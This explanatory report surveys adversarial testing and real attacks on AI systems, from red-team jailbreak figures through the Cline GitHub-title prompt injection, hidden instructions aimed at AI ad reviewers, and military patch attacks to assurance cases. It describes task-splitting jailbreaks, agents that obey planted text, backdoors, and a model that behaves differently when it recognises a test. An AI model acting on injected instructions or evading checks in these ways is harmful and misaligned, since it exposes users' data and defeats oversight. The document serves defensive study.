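4. exploitation
5. persistence, which in security work means keeping access once an attack has succeeded
6. impact assessment
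7. reporting
8. remediation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives unusually detailed figures on outside tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

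Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that the rules allowed. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but it doesn't report a comparison that would determine how much Fable 5.1 had helped.

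Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions, both on subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but acknowledged that its classifiers were unlikely to be perfectly robust.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse in AISI's tests. Citing OpenAI's documentation, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks automatically, according to Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer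 worked.

These reports can't establish that Fable 5.1 is safer than GPT-5.6, because the testers, their access and the tasks were different.

### When no one succeeds

Suppose testers find successful methods at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is

$$e^{-\lambda h}$$

This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*h*. If a 74-hour test produces no successes, the true rate could therefore still be as high as one success every 25 hours, at 95% confidence. For a 1,736-hour test with no successes, the upper limit is one every 580 hours.

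Even these limits are too optimistic if the real attackers are more skilled than the testers. Many short searches by different people also aren't equivalent to one long search. Active participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, while the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Nearly two hundred people who each stop after 26 hours could all miss a method that one person would find in 100 hours.

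A developer can still use such a result to argue that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but this gives little assurance if an attacker can practise undetected or if one successful attack would be disastrous.

### The lack of common methods

Critics complain that red teams lack common methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Work on constitutional classifiers supports this complaint, because the criteria for a universal jailbreak vary even within one company. Sharma and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues require only a majority in their definition, but they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak on the basis that no method got answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in their final version got answers to at least six of the eight, so it appears to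 meet their own definition.

OWASP's manual is one response to the criticism, since it aims for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. In July 2026 Anthropic also published a draft scale of jailbreak severity, developed with partners. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale, two teams could agree that a partial jailbreak exists and argue about its importance, which would be an improvement on the Fable 5 dispute.

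Even with a common procedure, testers differ in skill, and a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative once developers train against it. Red teams probably need to standardise their reports more than their attacks. If every report gave the hours each tester spent, the access they had, what counted as a successful attack and the exact version they attacked, a reader could at least tell whether a test found no successful attacks because the defence was strong or because the test was short.

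## Records of real attacks and surveys of practice

Criminals attack deployed AI systems and, unlike red teams working at a developer's request, choose their own targets and methods. But the public record contains very little evidence of the optimised attacks that researchers study. The documented cases mostly involve stolen photographs, copied text or instructions typed by hand.

### Fraud and filter evasion

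From 2018, fraudsters in China got past the face recognition that protected a government tax system and issued false invoices under other people's identities. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reports that the fraudsters stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live ones, and obtained $77 million. Adversarial training would probably not have helped, because the system matched the faces to the right people but failed to detect that those people weren't present.

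In 2019, researchers evaded a malware detector made by the antivirus company Cylance. The detector used a list of trusted software to avoid false alarms. The researchers worked out what was on the list and added text from it to malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. Spammers had evaded email filters in much the same way more than a decade earlier, by adding "good words" to their messages. Other researchers used a transfer attack to evade a spam filter made by Proofpoint, training a copy of the filter on information that the product left in each email. The rest of Proofpoint's detection system still worked. Raff and colleagues class both cases as weaknesses that outsiders reported to the companies, without confirmed criminal use.

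### Prompt injection in deployed assistants

In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and documents. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user, and Copilot could later follow them and leak the user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers, so EchoLeak was also a demonstration rather than a recorded attack.

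Cline, an AI coding tool, was the target of a real attack. Its developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how a report could carry instructions to the bot. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that Khan had tested this on a copy of the project and had tried to warn the developers, but got no response.

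Eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline. The attacker had put instructions in the title of a report, and the bot had carried them out, which led to the attacker obtaining the credential needed to publish. For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their machine. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download software. OpenClaw is a publicly available agent rather than malware, so the attacker probably did much less harm than this access allowed.

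Other injections have no known victims. In December 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions telling AI advertising reviewers to approve it. Its research team, Unit 42, found 24 injection attempts on one page. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes the scam page as the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but says nobody has confirmed a success against a deployed reviewer.

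A prompt injection may also come from a legitimate company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes error messages in which Alibaba Cloud asked customers' AI agents for the user's login name, the computer's public address and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that this was a measure against automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data.

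### How incident collections are built

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking, ATLAS describes attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access, and techniques are ways of achieving them. A case study breaks one attack into steps and assigns a technique to each. Companies and researchers can submit cases, and ATLAS labels each one as an incident or an exercise.

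The AI Incident Database collects public reports about each event. Its Cline entry, for example, links to the company's account, its security advisory, Khan's article and an analysis by a security firm. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) notes that the database mainly covers failures and misuse, with less on deliberate manipulation of AI systems.

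Counting entries in such collections can exaggerate the amount of crime. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks, most of them from ATLAS. Three were academic experiments, three were weaknesses that outsiders reported, and one was a dispute between Google and Microsoft over copied search results. Only the tax fraud was a crime with a known loss. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that people carried out without software help. This makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but it leaves out some real harm, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016.

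Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026. It matched common phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people check them. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

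The search missed unusual wording and most social media, and an injection found on a page may never have worked. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests some people were using shared tools.

### Why attacks go uncounted

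A successful evasion usually looks like normal operation. If a spam filter misclassifies a spam message as harmless, the log records it like any other harmless message. The operator learns of the error only if someone complains or checks, and even then may not be able to tell whether the sender altered the message to evade the filter.

Musser and colleagues, who summarised a 2022 workshop of security and AI experts, add that many security teams lack the machine-learning expertise to recognise such attacks. Companies that do find one rarely disclose it, and participants from industry and government said they had no trusted forum for sharing this information. Criminals also have good reason to keep a working method secret, so most published weaknesses come from researchers, who benefit from publishing. The records can show that an attack has happened, but not how common attacks are.

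### Surveys of organisations

Siva Kumar and others (2020) interviewed 28 organisations in 11 industries. Twenty-five lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse and others (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had experienced and the ones that worried them. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had more defences. Some attacks could therefore stay hidden, because an organisation that has never noticed an attack has less reason to install the tools that would detect one.

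*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey by Grosse and others, compared the six most-studied kinds of attack with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six could apply to systems in use, but researchers often assumed attackers had more information than they would normally get.

The survey samples are small, and respondents can report only the attacks they noticed. The surveys also predate companies' wide use of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how organisations deal with prompt injection now.

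### Whether real attackers compute gradients

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". When Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues checked this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), they found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and had passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group that the team examined closely, phishers had used decades-old tricks. Simple methods can be enough to evade detection. For example, a detector that recognises brands by their logos may fail if the phisher leaves the logo out.

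Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that attackers take the route to their goal that requires the least effort. Researchers usually measure effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A real system can also make queries much less useful. Facebook's spam detection doesn't respond instantly and has several layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not learn which one blocked a message.

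The phishing data is limited as evidence about whether attackers compute gradients, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. The detector could have confidently classified a well-optimised page as harmless, which would have kept that page out of the sample. Analysts also cannot always tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence but does not search for new evidence.

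Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best, as Square Attack does for images. If so, a gradient attack is still a useful test, because it may quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker would eventually find without gradients.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reach a similar view about military systems in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to US defence systems than academic work implies, because attackers need a lot of knowledge, may have no practical way to deliver the attack, and often have cheaper options.

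Their own experiment makes the knowledge requirement look less important. A small image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% under an attacker with full knowledge of it, and to 18% under an attacker who had neither its design nor its training data. The difficulty of delivering an attack is a better reason for doubt. An enemy who could change the pixels inside a military network could do more damage in other ways, and one who can't has to alter the physical object.

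### Whether most systems need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because other design choices can reduce the risk more cheaply. Their cost model compares an ordinary classifier with a robust one:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost of errors for the ordinary model, and the right side is the cost for the robust one. *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and an error under attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. The model assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier works, while the robust one makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth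 accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, this works out as follows, in percentage points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack errors cost the same | Cost 10 times as much | Cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Both assumptions favour the robust model, and the formula leaves out the extra computation needed to train it. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, far more than Bartoldson's group estimated for image models. A robust model can still be worthwhile for a bank that loses as much money from one successful attack as from a hundred ordinary errors.

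The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on *p*, which incident records can't provide. Raff and colleagues recommend that operators have experts check a random sample of inputs. If the experts find no attacks among 3,000 inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1%, provided that the experts would recognise one. That limit would be low enough for many businesses to decide against a robust model, but not for the bank, where 0.1% could justify losing 8.6 points of accuracy. An audit also measures only past attacks.

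Their alternatives to making a model robust include requiring a credit card or security key to query it, adding hand-written rules, and retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working. For the tax office, they suggest fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key.

Raff and colleagues treat Cylance as an exception to their argument because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. They consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also recommend robust models for some governments, banks and firms that supply models to others, once a risk assessment has identified the models most at risk.

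Their judgement that poisoning is unrealistic seems less well supported, because it assumes that an attacker would have to alter a lot of data, and Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example cryptographically, which would reveal later tampering but not poison already in a web page when the developer collected it.

### Falling costs, hostile text and accidental failures

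Attacks are arguably getting cheaper and easier to carry out. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Proofpoint found prompt-injection tools on sale from about $150 a month. Coding agents can now write gradient attacks that beat the best published ones, so an attacker needs less expertise. But Proofpoint found that attackers still rely heavily on deceiving people, because it works.

AI also makes ordinary hacking cheaper. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to get cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other firms. These attackers did not need to fool a classifier. Falling costs give good reason to expect more attacks of every kind, but they are not yet evidence that criminals are switching to adversarial examples.

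The records better support the reply that AI agents read hostile text all day. An attacker needs no gradients, queries or special access to write a GitHub title, and the Cline case shows that one title can be enough. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *AI agent security*, that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. So Apruzzese and colleagues can be right about gradients even though deployed models remain easy to attack.

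The Cline attack also supports the argument for better system design. Cline's developers could have denied the bot that read strangers' messages access to anything that led to the publishing credential. A model that resisted prompt injections better would have reduced the risk, but no model tested so far resists them all.

A third reply is that worst-case tests are useful even if nobody attacks, because they also reveal accidental failures. One accidental failure occurred in 2015, when Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas in unaltered photographs. But testing on a more varied set of faces would have been more likely to expose that fault than searching for tiny pixel changes. The incident records don't show how many accidents adversarial tests would have prevented, so the support for this reply comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

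## Case reports of testing before deployment

Some organisations have an AI system tested for a particular job, such as checking for missing bolts on an assembly line, before they rely on it. A few testers and funders publish case reports on this work. These reports could provide evidence of faults found before they caused harm, which incident records lack.

### The steps of a test

A complete test of this kind has six steps:

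1. Define the use and the harm. If a bolt detector overlooks a missing bolt, a faulty part may end up in an aircraft, while a false alarm only delays the assembly line.
2. Choose the threat models. A visitor to the factory could put a sticker on a part, but only someone with access to the computers could change pixel values.
3. Attack the system, and vary ordinary conditions such as the lighting.
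4. Find the conditions of failure by increasing each change until the system makes more errors than the operator can tolerate.
5. Repair the system or restrict its use. The developer might retrain the model, or the operator might have a person inspect badly lit parts.
6. Retest, because a repair can cause new faults. Later updates need testing too.

Advai, the tester, acknowledges that its clients need their own experts to judge how the failures it finds compare with the risk the clients are willing to accept.

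### British defence work

In 2020 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology for the UK Ministry of Defence, began paying Advai to develop attacks and defences for vision and language models. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, published in April 2025, describes the results. Advai later worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) on printed patches that make a vision system mislabel an object or miss it. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, gives the example of a drone that mistakes a van for a tree.

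By spring 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of the work with Dstl. Sully says the company can now design patterns without access to the target model and make them look like existing patterns. Both abilities would be valuable, because an attacker rarely has a copy of the enemy's model and people can easily spot a garish patch.

However, DASA doesn't give success rates, name the models that the patches fooled, or describe the distances and weather. These details matter because attacks often fail on systems they weren't designed for, as most did on the four commercial cars.

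DASA also doesn't report whether anyone used the patches to test a British military system, or repaired or restricted a system as a result. Its account, a success story about a company it funded, is reasonable evidence that Advai built attack tools, but not that any military system is now safer. Patterns that hide a van from a drone could also serve as camouflage, so testing British systems may not have been the only aim.

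DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* (2023) lists a £314,434 contract for the physical patches and a £296,415 contract for a "one shot" attack on vision systems. The patch contract ran from January to December 2023, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website. The published schedule for the "one shot" contract has five deliverables, but officials blacked out every description, delivery date and individual price.

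DASA also credits Advai with a system that automatically retrains models in the field. This could fix a weakness quickly, but each retraining produces a model that nobody has tested. The operator would need to retest the new model automatically before using it.

### Advai's civilian cases

Advai has also written case studies of its commercial work. The UK government and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, have published them, but neither reports having checked the results.

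Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* covers a system that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Advai tried to get past the face match and the "liveness" check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Advai used fake and manipulated images, and attacks on the features the model uses to represent a face.

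Advai found that beards, glasses and sex-based features had too much influence on the model. It recommended more varied training data and mentions later improvements, but gives no figures from before or after them. It also doesn't say whether these features caused false rejections or false acceptances. A false rejection inconveniences a customer who has grown a beard, but a false acceptance may let a stranger wearing the right glasses into the customer's account. An operator would need both error rates for people with and without each feature.

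The report has some practical value even without numbers, because other operators could check their own systems for the same weaknesses. Advai admits that its attacks may not cover every real situation, that the system will need regular reassessment, and that its recommendations may make the system more complex and expensive.

OECD's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* describes how Advai tests object-detection models for security cameras. Advai first tests a model with camera noise, rotation and changes in lighting, then with small adversarial changes. If the model handles fog badly because its training images contain little of it, Advai may suggest adding artificial fog to ordinary pictures and training on those. The case study doesn't report what Advai found in any particular camera system.

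Advai also claims that adversarial changes are a reliable way to assess robustness to natural problems. The laboratory evidence is less favourable, since one adversarially trained classifier did much worse than an ordinary one on foggy images. Advai warns that making a model more robust may reduce its accuracy, and that the model needs to be reassessed whenever the developer updates it or adds new data.

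Advai's report on operational boundaries recommends making a named manager responsible for the limits and keeping a record of the findings. But the report doesn't include any boundary that Advai set for a client, or the failure rates used to set one. Advai claims that testing confirms the "precise conditions" in which a system is unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that the tests aren't exhaustive.

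### How a boundary could work

Suppose a security camera has to detect people at a depot gate, and the operator can tolerate missing 2% of them. The tester takes 1,000 pictures of one person each at every level of fog. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Visibility | People missed | Miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 metres | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 500 metres | 8 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
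| 200 metres | 14 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 metres | 45 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 metres | 180 | 18% | 20% |

The measured miss rate at 200 metres is below 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.2%. A cautious operator would therefore rely on the detector only when visibility is at least 500 metres, and post a guard at the gate when it is lower. More testing might justify a looser rule. If the tester took 4,000 pictures at 200 metres and the detector missed 56 people, the measured miss rate would still be 1.4%, but the upper limit on the true rate would fall to about 1.7%. The operator could then use the detector alone whenever visibility is at least 200 metres.

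This rule works because a sensor at the gate can measure visibility. Suppose the tester also tries printed patches, and the detector misses 1% of people when the patch covers 1% of their body, 8% when it covers 5%, and 40% when it covers 10%. The operator can't turn these results into a similar rule, because intruders choose the size of their patches and the detector gives no warning when it misses someone. The operator needs a different safeguard, such as a locked gate or a second type of sensor.

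The patch results are also less certain than the fog results, because another attacker may design a better patch that works at 1%, whereas fog doesn't adapt to the detector. An operational boundary is therefore most useful for conditions that the operator can measure or control.

### Factory tests with published figures

HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) contains six case reports from a British network of manufacturing research centres. One concerns a bolt detector that the aerospace and defence company Thales developed with NMIS, one of those centres. The detector checks assembly work through a camera. It scored 81.9% on a standard measure that combines how many bolts a model finds with how many false detections it makes. The testers then attacked it and altered the images in ordinary ways:

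| Test | Reported effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Random noise | None |
| Patch with ε = 0.01 | None |
| PGD with small changes | Fell by 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Fell by 66.7% |
| Bright lighting | Fell by 83% |
| Normal sharpness | Fell by 98% |
| Normal contrast | Fell by 28% |
| Overexposure | Fell by 26% |

The testers concluded that the detector was not safe for production. They recommended retraining it on more varied images and on attacks, documenting the lighting and exposure it needs, and keeping a person involved in the checks.

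The worst failures occurred under ordinary conditions, and the testers found them by making simple changes to the images, without an adversarial search. If the detector almost stops working on images of normal sharpness, it can fail without an attack. PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks would normally require someone to alter the images between the camera and the model, and the testers don't explain who could do that.

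The attack figures are hard to interpret because HVM Catapult doesn't give the number of images. A test on just three images could produce the reported drops of one third and two thirds, but so could a larger test. If the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on two images out of three, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 9% to 99%. The patch result is also weak evidence. If ε is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch changed each pixel value by less than 3 on a 0–255 scale, while a real sticker can change it by any amount.

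HVM Catapult also gives overall scores without explaining how it calculated them. The detector got 81% for consistent performance across conditions, even though its performance fell by 98% in one of them. An operator who looked only at the overall score could easily miss that drop.

Another of the six reports covers a robot for inspecting sites in industries such as rail and construction. Users type instructions in ordinary language, and a language model turns them into commands for the robot. It produced the correct output for 88% of valid instructions and scored 65% for consistency. It safely handled 81% of invalid or nonsensical instructions, but scored only 17% on unclear or unusually worded ones. The testers recommended that an operator supervise or approve every command until the system improves.

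The testers didn't report any deliberate attacks on the robot, so these scores reflect ordinary mistakes. They also don't say how many instructions they tried. Elsewhere they put the error rate for valid instructions at 35%. That figure contradicts the 88% and seems to come from the consistency test.

In a third case, an ultrasound tool for finding defects in composite materials worked only on the type of material it was trained on, so the testers judged it unsuitable for parts made of other materials. Inspectors can easily apply this limit by checking what a part is made of before using the tool.

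HVM Catapult presents these reports as evidence for independent testing, but NMIS had helped to develop the bolt detector it assessed. HVM Catapult also offers testing to industry, so it benefits from showing that testing finds serious faults. The reports are still more useful than Advai's because HVM Catapult was willing to publish bad results.

### GARD's public tools

The bolt detector's testers used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software for attacking and defending models. Researchers first developed it independently, and the US military research agency DARPA then improved it through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, according to DARPA (2021). GARD aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks.

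DARPA's *GARD* lists three other public resources. Armory is a platform for running repeatable tests of defences in realistic scenarios. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors. A collection from Google Research contains sample defences, called "test dummies", that each represent a common approach.

Other researchers can use these resources to repeat a test and find mistakes in it, which they can't do with Advai's case studies. But public tools don't show how well a particular military system performs. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that DARPA gave some of GARD's work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt it for military use. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Communications of the ACM that there may be "no silver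 bullet" and that the aim was to make systems very difficult to fool.

### The National Academies' study

In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, a National Academies committee questioned how much laboratory results apply to military systems. It found that existing research considers attacks that need unrestricted access to a model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the system is well protected. It also judged that standard research datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in the field, and that defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones.

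The committee qualifies the first finding later in the same chapter, noting that an enemy might use a transfer attack or alter the surroundings so that the system's sensors collect misleading data. Restricting access to the model therefore removes some threats, but physical testing is still needed.

The committee also recommends that, when a system might contain a backdoor, testers plant a simulated one and check whether the system's monitor detects the model's misbehaviour. Testers can't try every possible trigger, but this lets them test the monitor without having to find a real backdoor. The test works only if a real backdoor would cause similar misbehaviour.

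### SABER

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack complete military systems in realistic exercises. The programme exists because, according to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

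Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out the plan. The red team first tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then tries to make a drone fail its mission. It can combine physical objects, attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare. Each system gets nine months of work, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

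$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},\qquad P=\frac{N}{B}$$

where *B* is the system's performance without an attack and *N* is its performance under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The goal is for *R* to rise 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

In a hypothetical example, an attack slows a vehicle from 10 mph to 4 mph, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, *R* is about 2.2. If the red team later achieves the same slowdown in half the time and at half the cost, *R* rises by 38% to about 3.1, although the attack does no more damage than before. Readers would therefore need all three components to know what had changed.

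The formula also seems wrong for the drone. Bastian lists the mission failure rate as *N*, so a more successful attack would increase *P* and reduce the red team's score. The success rate under attack would make more sense as *N*.

SABER should produce better evidence about complete systems than GARD did, but the public may see little of it. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), participants in the exercises need Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. The exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to very little. If DARPA releases the results, they could help settle how much an attacker needs to know.

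The SABER programme does not cover improving the systems' defences, although the red team will share its findings with the teams that run the systems. The work is at an early stage. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026.

### What would make a case report checkable

Case reports can show that testers found a fault in time for someone to act on it, and the bolt detector is a good example despite the missing sample sizes. They can't show how often testing finds serious faults, because suppliers and clients choose which cases to publish. They also provide little evidence that repairs work unless they include a retest, and neither Advai nor HVM Catapult published retest results.

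To make a report checkable, the tester should publish the number of trials and failures under each condition, including trials without an attack. The report also needs the same details as a red team's report, including the exact version tested and the access the attacker had. The client should set the tolerated failure rate before seeing the results, so that it can't choose a limit the system happens to meet.

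Confidentiality doesn't prevent most of this. The researchers who attacked the four commercial cars withheld the manufacturers' names but published their test conditions and results. If a client won't release its model, the tester could also run the same procedure on a public model and publish the code and data. Other researchers could then check whether the method works, though they couldn't verify the client's results.

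Military organisations have a stronger reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help an enemy. They could publish only how many systems they tested, how many failed and how many passed a retest after repair, and let an independent assessor with security clearance check the full results. If they also registered each test before it began, the assessor could check that they had not left out any failures.

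## From test results to a deployment decision

An operator with a full set of test results still has to decide whether they justify using the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so others can check it for gaps.

Suppose a company wants a face-verification gate at a laboratory door. A visitor taps a staff card, and a model compares the visitor's face with the stored photograph of the card's owner. A guard watches the door, and the card stops working after three refusals. The figures for this gate are invented.

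### A worked assurance case

The company's top-level claim is that the gate and guard together are good enough to control entry. Before testing, the company set two limits. The gate must admit fewer than 1 in 10,000 people who try someone else's card without a disguise. Together, the gate and guard must admit fewer than 1 in 20 people who prepare an attack.

The argument is that an outsider with a stolen card can get in only by resembling the owner, deceiving the camera, tampering with the equipment or using a weakness someone planted in the model. If each route is closed or rarely works, the top-level claim follows.

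| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate admits fewer than 1 in 10,000 undisguised impostors | No false matches in 30,000 random trials | The test faces may not resemble the people who will try the door |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 prepared impostors get past gate and guard | Ten hired teams failed to fool the gate, and the guard stopped 20 out of 20 people with fake faces | A good mask may fool both |
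| Nobody can send pictures straight to the model | Engineers tried to break into the camera link and failed | A maintenance contractor may have access |
| The model has no backdoor | The supplier's training records and a scan of the weights | Queries can't reveal a well-made backdoor, and the records may be false |
| The gate in use is the one the company tested | A log of software versions and settings | The supplier may update the model remotely |

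Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters of an example safety case and treats an unresolved one as a sign that the case needs more evidence, not that it will fail. One unresolved defeater is that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. That would badly weaken an argument that the model is incapable of harm, but not an argument that relies on outside controls. Similarly, some doubts about the model matter less if the guard at the laboratory would stop the attacker anyway.

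The argument can also fail when every row of the table is true, because the list of routes may be incomplete. For example, an outsider could follow an employee through the open door, and the list doesn't include that route. A security guard would probably notice the omission sooner than a machine-learning expert would.

### What 30,000 trials can show

If each trial has an independent chance *p* of a false match, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

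$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no false matches in 30,000 trials, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A single false match would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the company would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further false matches, to support its original claim.

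The trials also have to be independent. A tester can get 30,102 comparisons from 174 people by comparing each person with everyone else's photograph. But if the model handles one person in 200 badly, a sample of 174 people has a 42% chance of including no such person. The number of people is often a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of comparisons.

Repeated testing weakens the result too. Suppose a supplier submits five versions of the model, each with a true false-match rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one completes its 30,000 trials without a failure is 23%. If the supplier repairs a model using the failures in the test set, the company needs new faces for the retest.

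### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Let *B* be the set of all inputs that wrongly open the gate, and *D* the population from which the tester draws at random. The trials support the statement

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}(x\in B)\le\frac{3}{n}$$

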